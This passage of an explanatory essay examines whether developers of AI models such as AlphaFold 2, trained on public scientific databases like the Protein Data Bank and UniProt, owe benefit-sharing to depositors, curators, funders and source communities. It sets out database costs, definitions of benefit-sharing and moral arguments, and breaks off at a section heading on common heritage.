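# Benefit-sharing obligations for AI built on public scientific data

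## Public scientific databases and the AI models trained on them

Some of the most valuable AI models in biology were trained on public scientific data, meaning research data that anyone may download from a database funded mainly by public or charitable money. The best known is AlphaFold 2, a program from the London company DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, who led the work, received half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. AlphaFold 2 was trained on protein structures that laboratories all over the world had shared through a free archive.

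Benefit-sharing means returning part of the value made from a resource to those who provided it or look after it. International agreements already call for it from companies that use plants, microbes and their genetic sequences. Whether AI developers owe something similar for scientific data is disputed. The answer depends largely on what a model takes from a database and who paid for the contents.

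### What the databases hold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does in a cell. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply, because DNA encodes it and sequencing machines read DNA fast. Finding the shape is slow. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), which described AlphaFold 2, reports that a single structure takes months to years of work.

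The Protein Data Bank (PDB) stores the shapes of proteins and other biological molecules. Each entry gives the positions of a molecule's atoms, usually worked out by X-ray crystallography or electron microscopy. The archive opened in 1971 with seven structures and now holds more than 260,000, according to *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (Chithari, Young and colleagues, 2026). Rutgers University, which houses the archive's US data centre, reports in *As the Protein Data Bank Thrives, Its Funding Is Renewed* that more than 60,000 scientists have freely contributed their data.

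Deposit in the Protein Data Bank (PDB) was voluntary at first, but Berman and Burley (2025) recount in *Protein Data Bank (PDB)* how that changed. Crystallographers published deposition guidelines in 1989, most journals came to require a PDB identifier before publishing a paper on a new structure, and many funders now require their grantees to deposit structures. Scientists who deposit structures today are therefore usually meeting a condition of publication or funding, so their deposits are not quite gifts.

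The file the public downloads also differs slightly from the one the depositor submitted. Software checks the atoms against the experimental measurements and known chemistry, and produces a validation report. Then a biocurator, a scientist who checks and describes data, compares the sequence with the sequence databases, gives the atoms of any bound small molecule their standard names, and adds notes, such as on mutations that cause disease. About 20 biocurators do this worldwide. In 2025 there were more than 20,000 new depositions, roughly a thousand for each biocurator, and the US centre alone received about 19,000 messages from depositors. The resulting uniformity matters a great deal for AI, because a program that reads a hundred thousand files cannot check with each depositor what an unusual atom name means.

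DNA and RNA sequences go to three archives: GenBank in the United States, the European Nucleotide Archive (ENA) and the DNA Data Bank of Japan (DDBJ). Research groups submit their sequences to one of them, each record gets a permanent accession number, and all three archives distribute copies, as *DDBJ update in 2025* describes. The raw reads in one US collection, the Sequence Read Archive, take up more than 50 petabytes, according to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). The whole Protein Data Bank (PDB) takes up about 1.4 terabytes, tens of thousands of times less.

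UniProt, the main catalogue of proteins, depends heavily on those archives. More than 95 per cent of the proteins in its central collection are translations of submitted gene sequences, according to *Developing SCL2205*, a paper on a protein dataset. Experts review a small part of the collection, called Swiss-Prot, and software annotates the rest. In the release of January 2026, UniProt (2026) listed 203,130,941 entries, 574,627 of them in Swiss-Prot. Curators build Swiss-Prot from the scientific literature, and the November release draws on 314,855 references, according to *UniProtKB/Swiss-Prot protein knowledgebase release 2026_04 statistics* (2026). That release added 332 sequences and revised the annotations of 506,048 entries. Many of the revisions are presumably automatic, but the ratio gives an idea of how much of the activity is upkeep.

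MGnify, at the European Bioinformatics Institute near Cambridge, mostly covers organisms that nobody has grown in a laboratory. Researchers take a sample of soil, seawater or gut contents, sequence all the DNA in it at once (metagenomics), and deposit the reads in ENA. MGnify's software then identifies the organisms and proteins in the sample.

### What AlphaFold 2 took from each

An AI model of this kind is a long calculation with millions of adjustable numbers, called model weights. Training is the search for good values for these weights. The developer's software repeatedly feeds in an example with a known answer, measures how far the model's output is from that answer, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Anyone who has the finished weights can run or adapt the model without the training records.

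For AlphaFold 2, the known answers came from the PDB. DeepMind downloaded a copy on 28 August 2019 and trained on structures released up to 30 April 2018. For each sequence, the model predicted the position of every atom heavier than hydrogen, and the software scored the prediction against the experimental coordinates. Through this training, the weights came to encode how protein chains bend and how their parts pack together. Jumper and colleagues give the example of hydrogen bonds, which the predicted structures form well even though nobody wrote a scoring rule for them into the program.

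A single sequence gives AlphaFold 2 little information about a protein's shape, so before each prediction a search program looks for related sequences, mostly versions of the same protein in other species. It lines them up in a table called a multiple sequence alignment, with one row per sequence and one column per position in the chain. Suppose that wherever position 40 changes from a small amino acid to a large one, position 112 changes from large to small. The two positions probably touch in the folded protein, since organisms in which the pair did not fit would have been less likely to survive. An alignment can contain many such patterns, and AlphaFold 2 learned to predict a protein's shape from them.

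The related sequences came from four collections. UniRef90 and Uniclust30 are condensed versions of UniProt's sequences, MGnify supplied environmental sequences, and the Big Fantastic Database (BFD) was a custom-made set of 2.2 billion sequences from UniProt, soil and marine catalogues and other environmental surveys. The alignments also served a second training task, in which the software hid or altered some of the letters and the model had to restore them. This taught the model how proteins vary without needing known structures as answers.

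DeepMind also supplemented the PDB with predicted structures. It first trained a model to predict structures for 355,993 sequences from Uniclust30. It then trained the final model from scratch, drawing 75 per cent of the training examples from those predictions and 25 per cent from PDB structures. Most of the examples therefore did not come directly from laboratory work, but the model that predicted them had itself learned from the PDB. Jumper and colleagues report that the design reaches high accuracy when trained on PDB structures alone, and that adding the predicted structures improves accuracy considerably. The main training run took about a week on 128 of Google's processor cores, and fine-tuning took another four days.

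AlphaFold 2 predicted protein structures much more accurately than other methods in the 2020 round of CASP, a regular blind test in which teams predict structures that laboratories have solved but not yet made public. Its median error for the protein backbone was 0.96 ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångström). The next best method's median error was 2.8 ångström.

Jumper and colleagues also tested how much the environmental sequences mattered by rerunning the CASP proteins with some databases left out of the search. On a 100-point scale, the mean score fell by only 0.4 points without BFD and 0.7 without MGnify, but by 6.1 without either. Most proteins' scores barely changed, while a few fell by more than 20 points. This is likely because accuracy drops steeply when an alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences, while sequences beyond the first 100 or so add little.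 The team used the same trained models throughout, so these numbers measure what the databases contribute when AlphaFold 2 runs, not what they contributed to its weights. AlphaFold 2 continues to draw on the sequence databases for every new prediction after training.

Public databases helped AlphaFold's developers interpret its predictions as well as train it. In the European Molecular Biology Laboratory's case study *AlphaFold uses open data and AI to discover the 3D protein universe* (2023), Jumper recalled that many predictions had long stretches of low confidence that the team had no idea how to interpret. The team learned from UniProt's annotations that those regions tend to be disordered, with no fixed shape to predict. "Public data were essential to the development of AlphaFold," he said. AlphaFold 3 also relies on public data. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions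 with AlphaFold 3* lists a PDB copy of 12 January 2023 for training and describes all its scientific datasets as freely available from public sources.

### Models that learn from sequences alone

Language models for biology can be trained without known structures. The ESM family, which began at Meta, learns by predicting hidden amino acids in protein sequences. The Evo family, from the Arc Institute in California, learns by predicting the next nucleotide in a DNA sequence. Neither task requires separate labels, because the sequences already contain the answers. The quantity of raw data therefore matters more than it did for AlphaFold 2, and these models depend less on the PDB and more on sequence archives.

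Training AI models on public databases lengthens the path from a sample to a product. *How can biological databases support the new UN mechanism for benefit-sharing* (Raposo, Faggionato and colleagues, 2026) traces one such path. Raw sequencing reads go into the European Nucleotide Archive (ENA), and MGnify turns them into annotated proteins. Meta's ESMFold, a structure predictor built on an ESM model, predicted structures for those proteins, producing the ESM Metagenomic Atlas of more than 600 million structures. The search tool Foldseek now includes the atlas, so a biologist who uses Foldseek may be benefiting from a seawater sample with four layers of processing in between.

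### What the databases cost and who pays

Berman and Burley broke down the 2023 budget of the Protein Data Bank's US data centre, which handled about 40 per cent of that year's depositions and safeguards the whole archive.

| Task | Budget in 2023 | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving, checking and annotating new structures | $2.8 million | about $420 per structure |
| Preserving the archive | $2.2 million | about $10 per structure per year |
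| Distributing the data | $2.5 million | about 30 cents per internet address served |

The total is $7.5 million, all from US federal agencies: the National Science Foundation, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy. The partner centres have their own funders. In Europe these include the European Bioinformatics Institute, the Wellcome Trust (a charity), two British research councils and the European Union. Public bodies fund the centres in Japan and China. Raposo and colleagues give a figure of tens of millions of dollars a year for all the world's biological databases together.

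Berman and Burley estimated that recreating the contents of the Protein Data Bank (PDB) would cost about $21 billion for the 214,070 structures it held in 2023, or close to $100,000 each. RCSB PDB, the US centre, now puts the cost at more than $23 billion. These estimates come from people who have run the archive, and they include the cost of repeating every experiment, which no AI developer would want to do. For example, the PDB has more than 700 structures of a single HIV enzyme. DeepMind's training procedure sampled proteins with many near-duplicates less often, so the 700th structure was worth much less to DeepMind than the first.

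At a replacement cost of $100,000 each, the 17,063 structures deposited in 2023 represent about $1.7 billion of laboratory work. Berman and Burley estimate that looking after the data costs about 1 per cent of what it costs to determine the structures. Even if the replacement figure is heavily discounted, a developer that paid all of the archive's running costs would cover only a small fraction of the spending that produced the data.

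The record on recent funding is mixed. According to Rutgers University, US agencies renewed the PDB centre's core grants at $49.4 million through 2028. The grants for 2019 to 2023 came to $34.3 million, so this is a 44 per cent rise before inflation. Yet Chithari and colleagues, who work at the centre, wrote in September 2026 that federal funding does not keep pace with inflation while depositions keep growing. The grant totals do not show funding falling behind inflation, but Chithari and colleagues may be referring to the value a multi-year award loses as it runs.

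Other collections seem to be worse off. *Sustaining Scientific Collections in the Age of AI*, a 2026 policy paper from the Federation of American Scientists, describes US budget cuts and new limits on indirect costs (the part of a grant that pays for overheads) as an "existential threat" to scientific collections. It argues that AI companies should help pay. Its examples are mostly physical collections, such as the herbarium at Duke University. The paper is evidence of strain in American research infrastructure generally, but it does not document a cut to the PDB, UniProt or GenBank.

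UniProt has shrunk its central collection over the same period for a different stated reason, to reduce redundancy and speed up searching. UniProt (2025) announced that it would keep reviewed entries, proteins from selected reference proteomes (complete protein sets chosen to represent a species), and unreviewed entries with important experimental data. Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder (2026), in *UniProt data pruning and the growing invisibility of the dark proteome*, counted 125.9 million entries removed in 2025 and another 58.8 million marked for removal in 2026, with 141.1 million staying. The removed sequences remain in UniParc, an archive of more than a billion records, but with less annotation. The losses are uneven, and only 22.6 per cent of entries for archaea, a large group of single-celled organisms, stay in the main collection. Since AlphaFold 2 does badly on proteins with few known relatives,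 a modeller who searches only the smaller collection could get less accurate predictions for these neglected groups.

Such a resource can also run without public money. The Cambridge Structural Database, which dates from 1965 and holds 1.4 million crystal structures, no longer has public funding and charges subscribers. Individual structures are free to download, but *Crystallography in Open Science and its open educational resources* notes that nobody can download the whole collection. By contrast, DeepMind downloaded the entire PDB.

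### Automated downloads

Bulk downloads and other automated requests now account for about 53 terabytes of GenBank's monthly traffic, compared with about 1.3 terabytes for all other use, according to Raposo and colleagues. The automated total includes traffic from university pipelines and from other databases refreshing their copies, so it does not measure traffic from AI crawlers, the programs that gather data from websites for AI companies. Use of the PDB is also growing. Users downloaded more than 3.1 billion structure files in 2023, and RCSB PDB reports more than 4.7 billion data accesses in 2025.

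Training itself probably adds little to the cost of distributing the data. A full copy of the PDB is 1.4 terabytes, and a developer needs to download it only once per training set. Repeated crawling by many companies could add more, but the US centre served users worldwide for $2.5 million at 2023 prices. If AI developers owe the databases something, compensation for server use is probably a minor part of it.

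### Public upkeep and private gains

Companies were profiting from these archives well before AlphaFold. Berman and Burley found about 10,000 US patents that mention the PDB by mid-2022, and the leading holders of such patents worldwide have included Genentech, Amgen and DuPont as well as universities. They also concluded that open PDB structures had helped in the discovery and development of all 34 new small-molecule cancer drugs that US regulators approved between 2019 and 2023. Drug firms keep copies of the archive behind their own firewalls, and download counts don't include their use of those copies.

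AI developers are a new kind of beneficiary, able to train a model on an entire archive and build a business on it. DeepMind made AlphaFold 2's code and predictions free to all, but its parent company, Alphabet, also founded Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to discover drugs with this line of models. The PDB charges neither drug firms nor AI developers, and its terms don't limit how they use the data. Taxpayers and charities continue to pay for the biocurators and servers, while the company that sells a drug or model keeps the income, apart from taxes and whatever it chooses to give back.

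## What benefit-sharing means, who would owe it and to whom

When a developer gives money to a database or publishes a model for free, some people will call it benefit-sharing and others will call it charity. Calling it benefit-sharing implies that the developer owed something.

### A working definition

Ethicists and lawyers used the term "benefit-sharing" for years without defining it. The philosopher Doris Schroeder (2007), in *Benefit sharing*, called the term almost unique in that respect and proposed a definition for research on human genetic material, which *Is benefit sharing with research participants lawful in South Africa?* quotes in full. She defined benefit-sharing as giving a portion of the advantages or profits from using such material to the people who provided it, "to achieve justice in exchange". She particularly emphasized people who might otherwise lack access to the resulting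 medicines, and added that benefits must not become unethical inducements.

Many writers still don't define benefit-sharing. *A scoping review of considerations and practices for benefit sharing in biobanking* covered 29 articles, of which only 12 defined the term. Seven of those used Schroeder's wording with slight changes. Dauda and Dierickx (2013), in *Benefit sharing*, give a version that extends to genetic resources in general and to traditional knowledge.

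For scientific databases, the recipients should also include the people who maintain the resource, such as the biocurators of the Protein Data Bank (PDB). Benefit-sharing then means that a developer who gains from using a resource gives part of that gain to those who provided or maintain it, and does so because of their contribution.

The gain can take forms other than money. The Ethics Committee of the Human Genome Organisation (HUGO), an international body of geneticists, defined a benefit in its *Statement on Benefit Sharing* (2000) as a good that contributes to the well-being of a person or community. An AI developer could give computing time, model weights or a cleaned-up dataset.

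Schroeder's handbook chapter *Benefit Sharing* (2019) separates two ideas that the term covers. Under fairness in exchange, only people who contributed to research have a claim to something in return. Under distributive fairness, the benefits of science should reach everyone. UNESCO's 2005 declaration on bioethics takes the distributive view, as did the HUGO committee, which wanted companies to give perhaps 1 to 3 per cent of annual net profit to health care or humanitarian work. In AI policy, GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* also uses the term in a distributive sense, for efforts to speed up international access to AI's benefits, regardless of who supplied the training data.

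Distributive fairness may be the more important ideal, but it can't explain what training on the PDB adds to a developer's duties, because under it a company that had trained only on its own private experiments would owe humanity just as much. The claim specific to public scientific data is about fairness in exchange.

### Payments that look similar

A price is what someone charges for access they could refuse. UK Biobank, which holds health and genetic data on half a million British volunteers, charges researchers £3,000 to £9,000 for the first three years, depending on the data they want. The fee covers the cost of handling applications and does not rise if the research leads to a blockbuster drug.

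The Federation of American Scientists wants scientific collections to charge AI companies too, by requiring a licence for data used to train for-profit models. It notes that American research facilities already charge industry, and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology sells peanut butter as a reference material for $1,200. The licence fee would take the form of a price, but the federation's reason for it is a benefit-sharing one, that companies should help sustain what they profit from.

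A copyright royalty goes to whoever owns the rights in a work, in return for permission to copy it. The Bookseller reported that the academic publisher Wiley expected to make $44 million from licensing its authors' work to AI companies, with authors paid according to their contracts. A technician who made the measurements in a paper but holds no rights in the text would receive no royalty.

Owners of private data can also bargain for a share of revenue. The start-up Harell Data supplies AI developers with protein data from other companies, and those companies get a share of what the developers pay. The scientists who filled the PDB "never got a nickel", according to Timmerman Report's *Harell Data Debuts With $15M To Change Incentives* (2026). Harell's suppliers have leverage because they can withhold their data, whereas PDB depositors have already made theirs public.

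Taxpayers owe tax to a state regardless of what resources they used. A drug firm pays corporation tax on its profits even if its chemists have never used the PDB, and the government may spend the money on roads. Some proposals share features with taxes. *Digital Sequence Information between Benefit-Sharing and Open Data* (Klünker and Richter, 2022) describes a 1 per cent levy on retail sales of genetic resources that biodiversity negotiators were considering in 2022. Sellers would have paid it much like a sales tax, but the money would have gone to an international benefit-sharing fund. *The Windfall Clause* (2019) proposes that AI companies pledge a share of their profits that rises as those profits grow relative to the world economy. The rates resemble income tax brackets, but companies would sign up voluntarily, and the amount they owed would not depend on what data they had trained on.

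A giver may withhold a gift without wronging anyone. Amazon Web Services supports UK Biobank so that researchers can store Biobank data in their projects for free. Researchers still pay for computing on the platform, so the gift may bring Amazon some business, but UK Biobank would have no grounds to call it unfair if Amazon ended the support.

Scholarly credit acknowledges where a result came from. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credited the PDB as instrumental to the protein research behind the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Scientists owe credit even for work that makes no money, because readers need to know the source. Credit can also benefit the recipient, for instance when a database's staff apply for their next grant, and the UNESCO declaration lists acknowledgement as a form that benefits may take. A citation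 is therefore a benefit, though it costs a company with large profits very little.

### How strongly an obligation binds

A moral obligation rests on reasons such as fairness to contributors, and it can apply even when no rule or signed agreement requires it. Those who ignore it may be blamed but face no other penalty.

A professional norm is a standard that members of a field expect of one another, often written into a code. Such a norm can expand and later narrow, as it did in the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for medical research. In 2000 the association added that every trial patient should afterwards have access to the best treatment the study identified. In 2008 it entitled patients to share any benefits of the study. By 2013 it had dropped that phrase and asked only for advance provision for participants who still needed the treatment. Schroeder notes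 very few success stories under the earlier versions.

A contract binds those who agreed to it. The South African company HG&H Pharmaceuticals sells Zembrin, a plant extract for anxiety and stress. Nigel Gericke, the doctor behind it, first read about indigenous uses of the plant in a library in Sydney. The knowledge was therefore already about as public as a protein structure is now. The company nevertheless agreed in 2008 to pay 5 per cent of sales into a trust fund for the San peoples, plus 1 per cent for the use of a San logo. South Africa also had a benefit-sharing statute by then, so generosity was not the company's only reason.

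A legal obligation applies whether or not the company agreed to it. Brazil, for example, requires users of its genetic sequence data to register, and to share benefits if they commercialise the results. Akpoviri, Baharum and Zainol (2023) write in *Digital Sequence Information and the Access and Benefit-Sharing Obligation* that breaches of such laws can lead to fines, imprisonment or the loss of patent protection. In 2019 the Indian Patent Office suspended work on a patent application because of unauthorised use of the genetic sequence of an Indian strain of a malaria parasite.

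Some arrangements fit none of these descriptions neatly. Governments have agreed that large companies profiting from public sequence data are "expected" to pay into the Cali Fund, a United Nations biodiversity fund. Raposo and colleagues note that such decisions carry political weight but are not binding. A company could legally decline to pay unless its own country's law required it.

### Who could claim a share

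Depositors supplied the measurements. Timmerman Report's remark about the nickel may be fair about income from AI, but most depositors received salaries and grants for the work, and many had to deposit their structures to publish. Their remaining claim is to a share of the value that nobody foresaw when those salaries were set.

The taxpayers and charities that funded the work have a claim somewhat like an investor's. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models*, a paper on AI trained on brain recordings, asks whether some of the value made from publicly backed datasets should go back into the institutions and communities that produced them. Taxpayers already recover something when a developer pays tax, but only in the country that collects it, so Japanese taxpayers who paid for crystallography gain nothing when an American company pays US tax.

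Database operators have a claim based on their daily work of maintaining the data. The European Bioinformatics Institute's *EMBL EBI impact report 2026* (2026) puts its user base at about 520,000, up 163 per cent from 198,000 in 2016. In a survey of more than 2,500 users, 71 per cent said that their work would be impossible without its resources or would take significantly more time and effort. In the same study, 42 per cent said its data contribute to AI and machine-learning models. The institute has an interest in such numbers. They show how many people would suffer if the upkeep stopped, but not that AI developers in particular owe the institute money.

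Countries of origin base their claim on the Convention on Biological Diversity, which recognises each state's sovereignty over the plants, animals and microbes in its territory. That claim is difficult to match to sequence records. Raposo and colleagues count 307 million sequences in the international archives, of which 17 per cent include a place of collection. About a third of the DNA data come from model organisms, the standard laboratory species, whose original collection sites are unknown.

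Indigenous peoples and local communities may have looked after a species for generations or discovered its uses. India's Kani people receive half of the licence fees and royalties from a drug based on a fruit they knew about, according to *Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander populations in genomic research*. Sequencing weakens the bargaining position of such communities because, as *Indigenous microorganisms and benefit sharing* explains, once a laboratory has sequenced a microbe, others can commercialise the sequence without going back to the community that consented to the sampling.

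People whose samples researchers sequenced have a claim because the data came from their bodies, but little law supports it. The biodiversity convention excludes human material, and in *Moore v. Regents* (1990) the California Supreme Court denied a patient property rights in his tissue. In 2023 the descendants of Henrietta Lacks, whose cells doctors took without consent in 1951, reached a confidential settlement with the company Thermo Fisher Scientific. *Cognitive sovereignty and decolonial public health* treats the settlement as proof that retroactive justice is possible. The settlement may well encourage other families, but it is private and binds no other company. The complaint was also about missing consent, so volunteers who agreed to open release could not make it. The HUGO committee recommended that participants at least receive thanks and news of the results, and opposed any financial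 gain from taking part.

Paying one of these claimants can leave the others with nothing. In the Zembrin deal, the San Council agreed to pass on half its income to communities in Namaqualand, because HG&H's researchers had studied the plant's uses there. Without that clause, the company could have kept its promise to the San while the people its researchers had interviewed got nothing. A developer that gave $10 million to the PDB would help pay biocurators, but no crystallographer, source country or patient would receive any of it. Even the database might not gain, because if its public funders responded by cutting their grants by $10 million, the benefit would go to taxpayers instead.

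### Four test cases

Suppose a university lab trains a protein model on the PDB and publishes it. OpenFold, an academic project, releases its models with the code and training data. The most obvious benefit is the model, which anyone with suitable computers can use, including many of the structural biologists whose data went into it. The lab gains papers and reputation. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* reports that drug companies that support OpenFold also get early access to its models. The definition leaves open whether giving something to everybody counts as returning it to the providers. A crystallographer can run the model, but a fishing community near the site of a seawater sample probably can't, and Schroeder's concern for people without access suggests that publication alone does too little for them. It is also unclear whether the lab should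 be responsible for profits that a drug company makes with its model.

The definition fits best when a company trains on the same data, keeps its model closed and sells drug candidates. The benefits are then the model, partners' payments for the candidates and the rise in the company's value, and they belong to the company and its investors. Patients may benefit years later, if a drug works and they can afford it. It is hard to decide how much the company should share, and when. If it receives $200 million from partners in a year and spends $300 million on research, it makes no profit. A share of net profit, as the HUGO committee proposed, would then be zero, even if early investors had sold their stakes for large gains. The definition also gives no way to separate what the PDB contributed from what the company's own experiments and engineers did.

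A general-purpose chatbot's trillions of words of training text may include pages from UniProt. The company earns subscription income, and users get answers about proteins. But companies often don't disclose their training data, as the Federation of American Scientists observes, so a database operator may be unable to show that the developer used its pages. Even if it can, the definition sets no minimum contribution. If any contribution is enough, almost everyone who ever wrote a web page has a claim. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) in effect accepts that conclusion. It argues that access to AI should not depend on ability to pay, because AI rests on knowledge the public produced. That argument is largely about distributive fairness and gives UniProt no special claim. The case is different if the chatbot looks up a UniProt entry while answering a question, because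 the answer then depends on an identifiable record.

A start-up might download an open protein model trained on the Protein Data Bank (PDB), adapt it to design industrial enzymes and sell the results without visiting the database. The income belongs to the start-up, but whether it comes from "using" the PDB depends on how use is defined. The law firm Goodwin, in *Forces of Law 2026* (2026), warns life-science companies that the influence of their data persists in a model's weights even after the recipient deletes the files. On that view, the start-up is using the PDB indirectly. The Cali Fund's terms likewise cover companies that benefit indirectly from sequence data.

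The definition doesn't specify whether the original developer's contribution, if it made one, also covers the start-up. If it doesn't, several companies could end up paying for the same data. If only those who download the data owe anything, a company could avoid owing anything by having a non-profit partner train the model and publish the weights, then building its business on those weights.

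## The moral arguments for returning value

Whether the start-up, or the developer whose weights it uses, owes anything depends on why a return would be due. Writers on AI and shared data give five main reasons: fair play, exploitation, contribution, common heritage and upkeep. These reasons support paying different recipients, so a developer could accept one and still have no reason to pay the people who would be owed under another.

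### Fair play

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart proposed in 1955 that people who benefit from a joint enterprise can owe its members something even if they never promised anything. John Rawls developed the idea in 1964 and called it the duty of fair play. Both wanted to explain why citizens should obey the law, but Simmons (1979), in *The Principle of Fair Play*, reads them as covering much smaller schemes too, such as a tenants' group that improves its building. For a scientific database the argument runs as follows:

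1. When people bear costs to keep up a scheme of mutual benefit, anyone who accepts the benefits should bear a fair share of the costs.
2. The Protein Data Bank (PDB) is such a scheme. Depositors give up exclusive use of their structures, biocurators check them, and funders pay.
3. Developers accept the benefits when they train models on the archive.
4. Developers should therefore bear a fair share of the costs.

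The best-known objection comes from Robert Nozick, who argued in 1974 that this principle would let people put us in their debt simply by doing us favours. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* recounts his example. Some neighbours set up a public address system and assign each of the neighbourhood's 365 people one day a year to play records, read the news and tell funny stories. One resident never agreed to this but has sometimes enjoyed the broadcasts. Nozick thought it obvious that she need not give up a day when her turn comes.

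The listener in Nozick's example could hardly avoid hearing the broadcasts, whereas developers train models on the Protein Data Bank deliberately. Simmons distinguishes receiving a benefit from accepting it. If a man is kidnapped and injected with a drug that makes him cleverer, he has benefited but has not accepted anything. A developer's engineers choose an archive, download it and spend months building software around it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, answer Nozick in the same way, pointing to the industrial effort that goes into turning public knowledge into AI systems. They also note that Nozick was arguing against obligations that others may enforce. A company could have a duty of fairness here even if it would be wrong to force the company to fulfil it.

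Simmons is sceptical about political obligation, and he sets a strict test for when benefits that people can't avoid create obligations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation*, he thinks they do so only for people who consider the benefits worth what they must give in return and know that a cooperative scheme provides them. DeepMind would probably pass even this test, since John Jumper called public data essential to AlphaFold.

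A harder problem for the argument is that the PDB has never required anything of people who only download. Hart had in mind members who follow the rules of a scheme and expect others to do the same. A student who downloads a structure for an essay breaks no rule and isn't free-riding, so it is unclear why a company that does the same would be. Simmons offers an answer. He sees no reason why rules must specify each person's part in advance, and he thinks it fair for burdens to grow with benefits. The student's share would then be close to zero, and a company that earned hundreds of millions from its model would owe much more. This is plausible, but it doesn't settle how much the company would owe. It also applies to the drug companies that have used the archive for decades, so charging only AI developers would require a reason to exempt companies such as Amgen.

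Fair play suggests what form a return might take, because the members' main burden is to deposit their own results. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite a norm that the sociologist Robert Merton called communalism, under which people who draw on the common pool of knowledge should add to it. The clearest free-rider is therefore a company that trains on the PDB while keeping thousands of its own structures private. It could do its part by depositing some of them, perhaps after a delay, or by helping with the running costs. On Hart's account, it would owe this to the members who cooperate, meaning depositors, operators and funders. It is not obvious that a country counts as a member because someone once collected seawater there.

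### Exploitation and unjust enrichment

It may seem that a gain can't be unfair if the provider loses nothing. Most philosophers who write about exploitation disagree. In one example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001), a hiker has got lost in the desert without water, and a seller demands $1,000 for a single bottle. If the hiker pays, he is much better off than if there had been no sale, since he survives. But as the philosopher Alan Wertheimer pointed out, he is worse off than he would have been with a fair sale. The same comparison is available to someone whose data a company has used:

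1. A gain is unfair if it comes from giving the other side less than a fair deal would have given them.
2. Developers get training data for almost nothing and build valuable models with them.
3. A fair deal would have given the providers some return.
4. Developers therefore owe the providers that return.

It is hard to say what the fair deal would have been. Wertheimer's own standard is the price in a hypothetical competitive market, where neither side is ignorant or under undue pressure. In such a market, prices tend towards the cost of supplying one more unit. Supplying one more copy of the PDB costs very little, so by this standard the fair price would be very low, and developers have hardly underpaid.

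Splitting the gains equally doesn't work as a standard either. Suppose the hiker values his life at $1 million and the water is worth nearly nothing to the seller. The hiker then gets 99.9 per cent of the combined gain from the sale, and by the equal-split standard he is exploiting the seller.

Defenders of the argument can reply that the price of a copy leaves out the cost of the experiments. If laboratories could never charge more than the cost of a download, no private investor would pay for a $100,000 structure. A better question is what providers and developers would have agreed to before the experiments, when the providers could still refuse. The companies that supply Harell Data with private protein measurements do get a share of revenue. But their data are valuable partly because competitors lack them, and publicly funded crystallographers would have solved most of their own structures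 even without AI developers. The hypothetical bargain might well give providers something, but no one knows how much.

Lawyers discuss a related idea called unjust enrichment. The legal scholar Wendy Gordon (1991), in *Toward a Third Approach*, suggests taking judges seriously when they use the phrase in intellectual property cases. They may be drawing an analogy with the law of restitution, which can make people liable for unjust gains. *Property, Intellectual Property, and Free Riding* takes the opposing view that free competition is the norm and exclusive rights over ideas are an exception. Everyday life supports this to some extent: a café that opens beside a new railway station profits from the passengers, and few people think it owes the railway a share. A gain must involve something more than benefiting from others' work to be unjust.

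An earlier wrong could be a reason to return value. On the philosopher Hillel Steiner's account, exploitation happens when one side gains more, and the other less, than they would have without some prior injustice. This argument is strongest for people who had no chance to set terms, such as a community whose microbes researchers collected without permission, or a patient like Henrietta Lacks. Everyone who later profits from their sequence data is better placed because of that. The natural remedy is money or other terms that these people agree to, provided someone can trace the data back to them. The argument hardly applies to a crystallographer who deposited a structure under a journal's ordinary rules.

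### Contribution

John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that people gain a right to things by mixing their labour with them. The Prindle Institute's *Who Should Own the Products of Generative AI?* applies this to AI and concludes that the people who wrote a program and the people who created its training data both have at least a partial claim to what it produces. Goetze (2024), in *AI Art is Theft*, goes further and argues that image generators involve an unethical kind of labour theft. "Theft" is a poor description of training on the PDB, whose terms permit it. A version that suits scientific data relies on what people deserve:

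1. People whose work makes something valuable deserve part of its value.
2. The work of depositors and biocurators makes protein models valuable.
3. They have received almost none of the income from those models.
4. They therefore deserve a part of it.

Developers can answer that their own skill and computing power made the difference. Every team in the 2020 CASP test could download the same public archive, yet DeepMind's predictions were far more accurate than the next best team's. The archive cannot explain that gap, because both teams had access to it.

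This explains well why DeepMind beat its rivals, but it doesn't show that the data deserve no credit for the model. Without the PDB, DeepMind's engineers would have had almost nothing to score their predictions against. Suppose a model is worth $100 million and would be worth nothing if either the data or the engineers were missing. If each gets credit for all the value that would be lost without it, the credits total $200 million, twice what the model is worth.

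Economists have faced the same problem. On one early twentieth-century account, an employer exploits an input by paying less than its marginal product, the extra output it adds. That standard can't divide the proceeds when the inputs are useless without each other. The developers' answer therefore supports giving them a share of the value, perhaps most of it, but not all.

The cost of producing training data is sometimes used to estimate how much it contributes to a model's value. In *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, Williams (2026) cites Kandpal and Raffel's finding that paying for a large language model's training text would cost more than all other parts of making the model, and concludes that the training material is responsible for most of the model's value. But data can be expensive to produce and add little, like the 700th structure of the same HIV enzyme. Inferring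 value from cost in this way depends on something close to the theory that labour determines value, which economists have largely given up, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

Depositors and biocurators have a much stronger claim to a return as a group than as individuals. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* observes that one person's brain patterns can't support an AI system, but recordings from tens of thousands of people can. Scholz, Freitag and colleagues (2022) make a similar point about DNA in *Multilateral benefit-sharing from digital sequence information*, writing that sequences have "zero value in isolation", because biologists analyse them by comparing them with others. A single depositor's protein structure likewise usually added close to nothing to AlphaFold 2. A developer could meet the group's claim with public credit and a payment to the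 field, such as a fund for new experiments. How large a payment the group deserves depends on whether anyone can measure the data's contribution.

### Common heritage and solidarity

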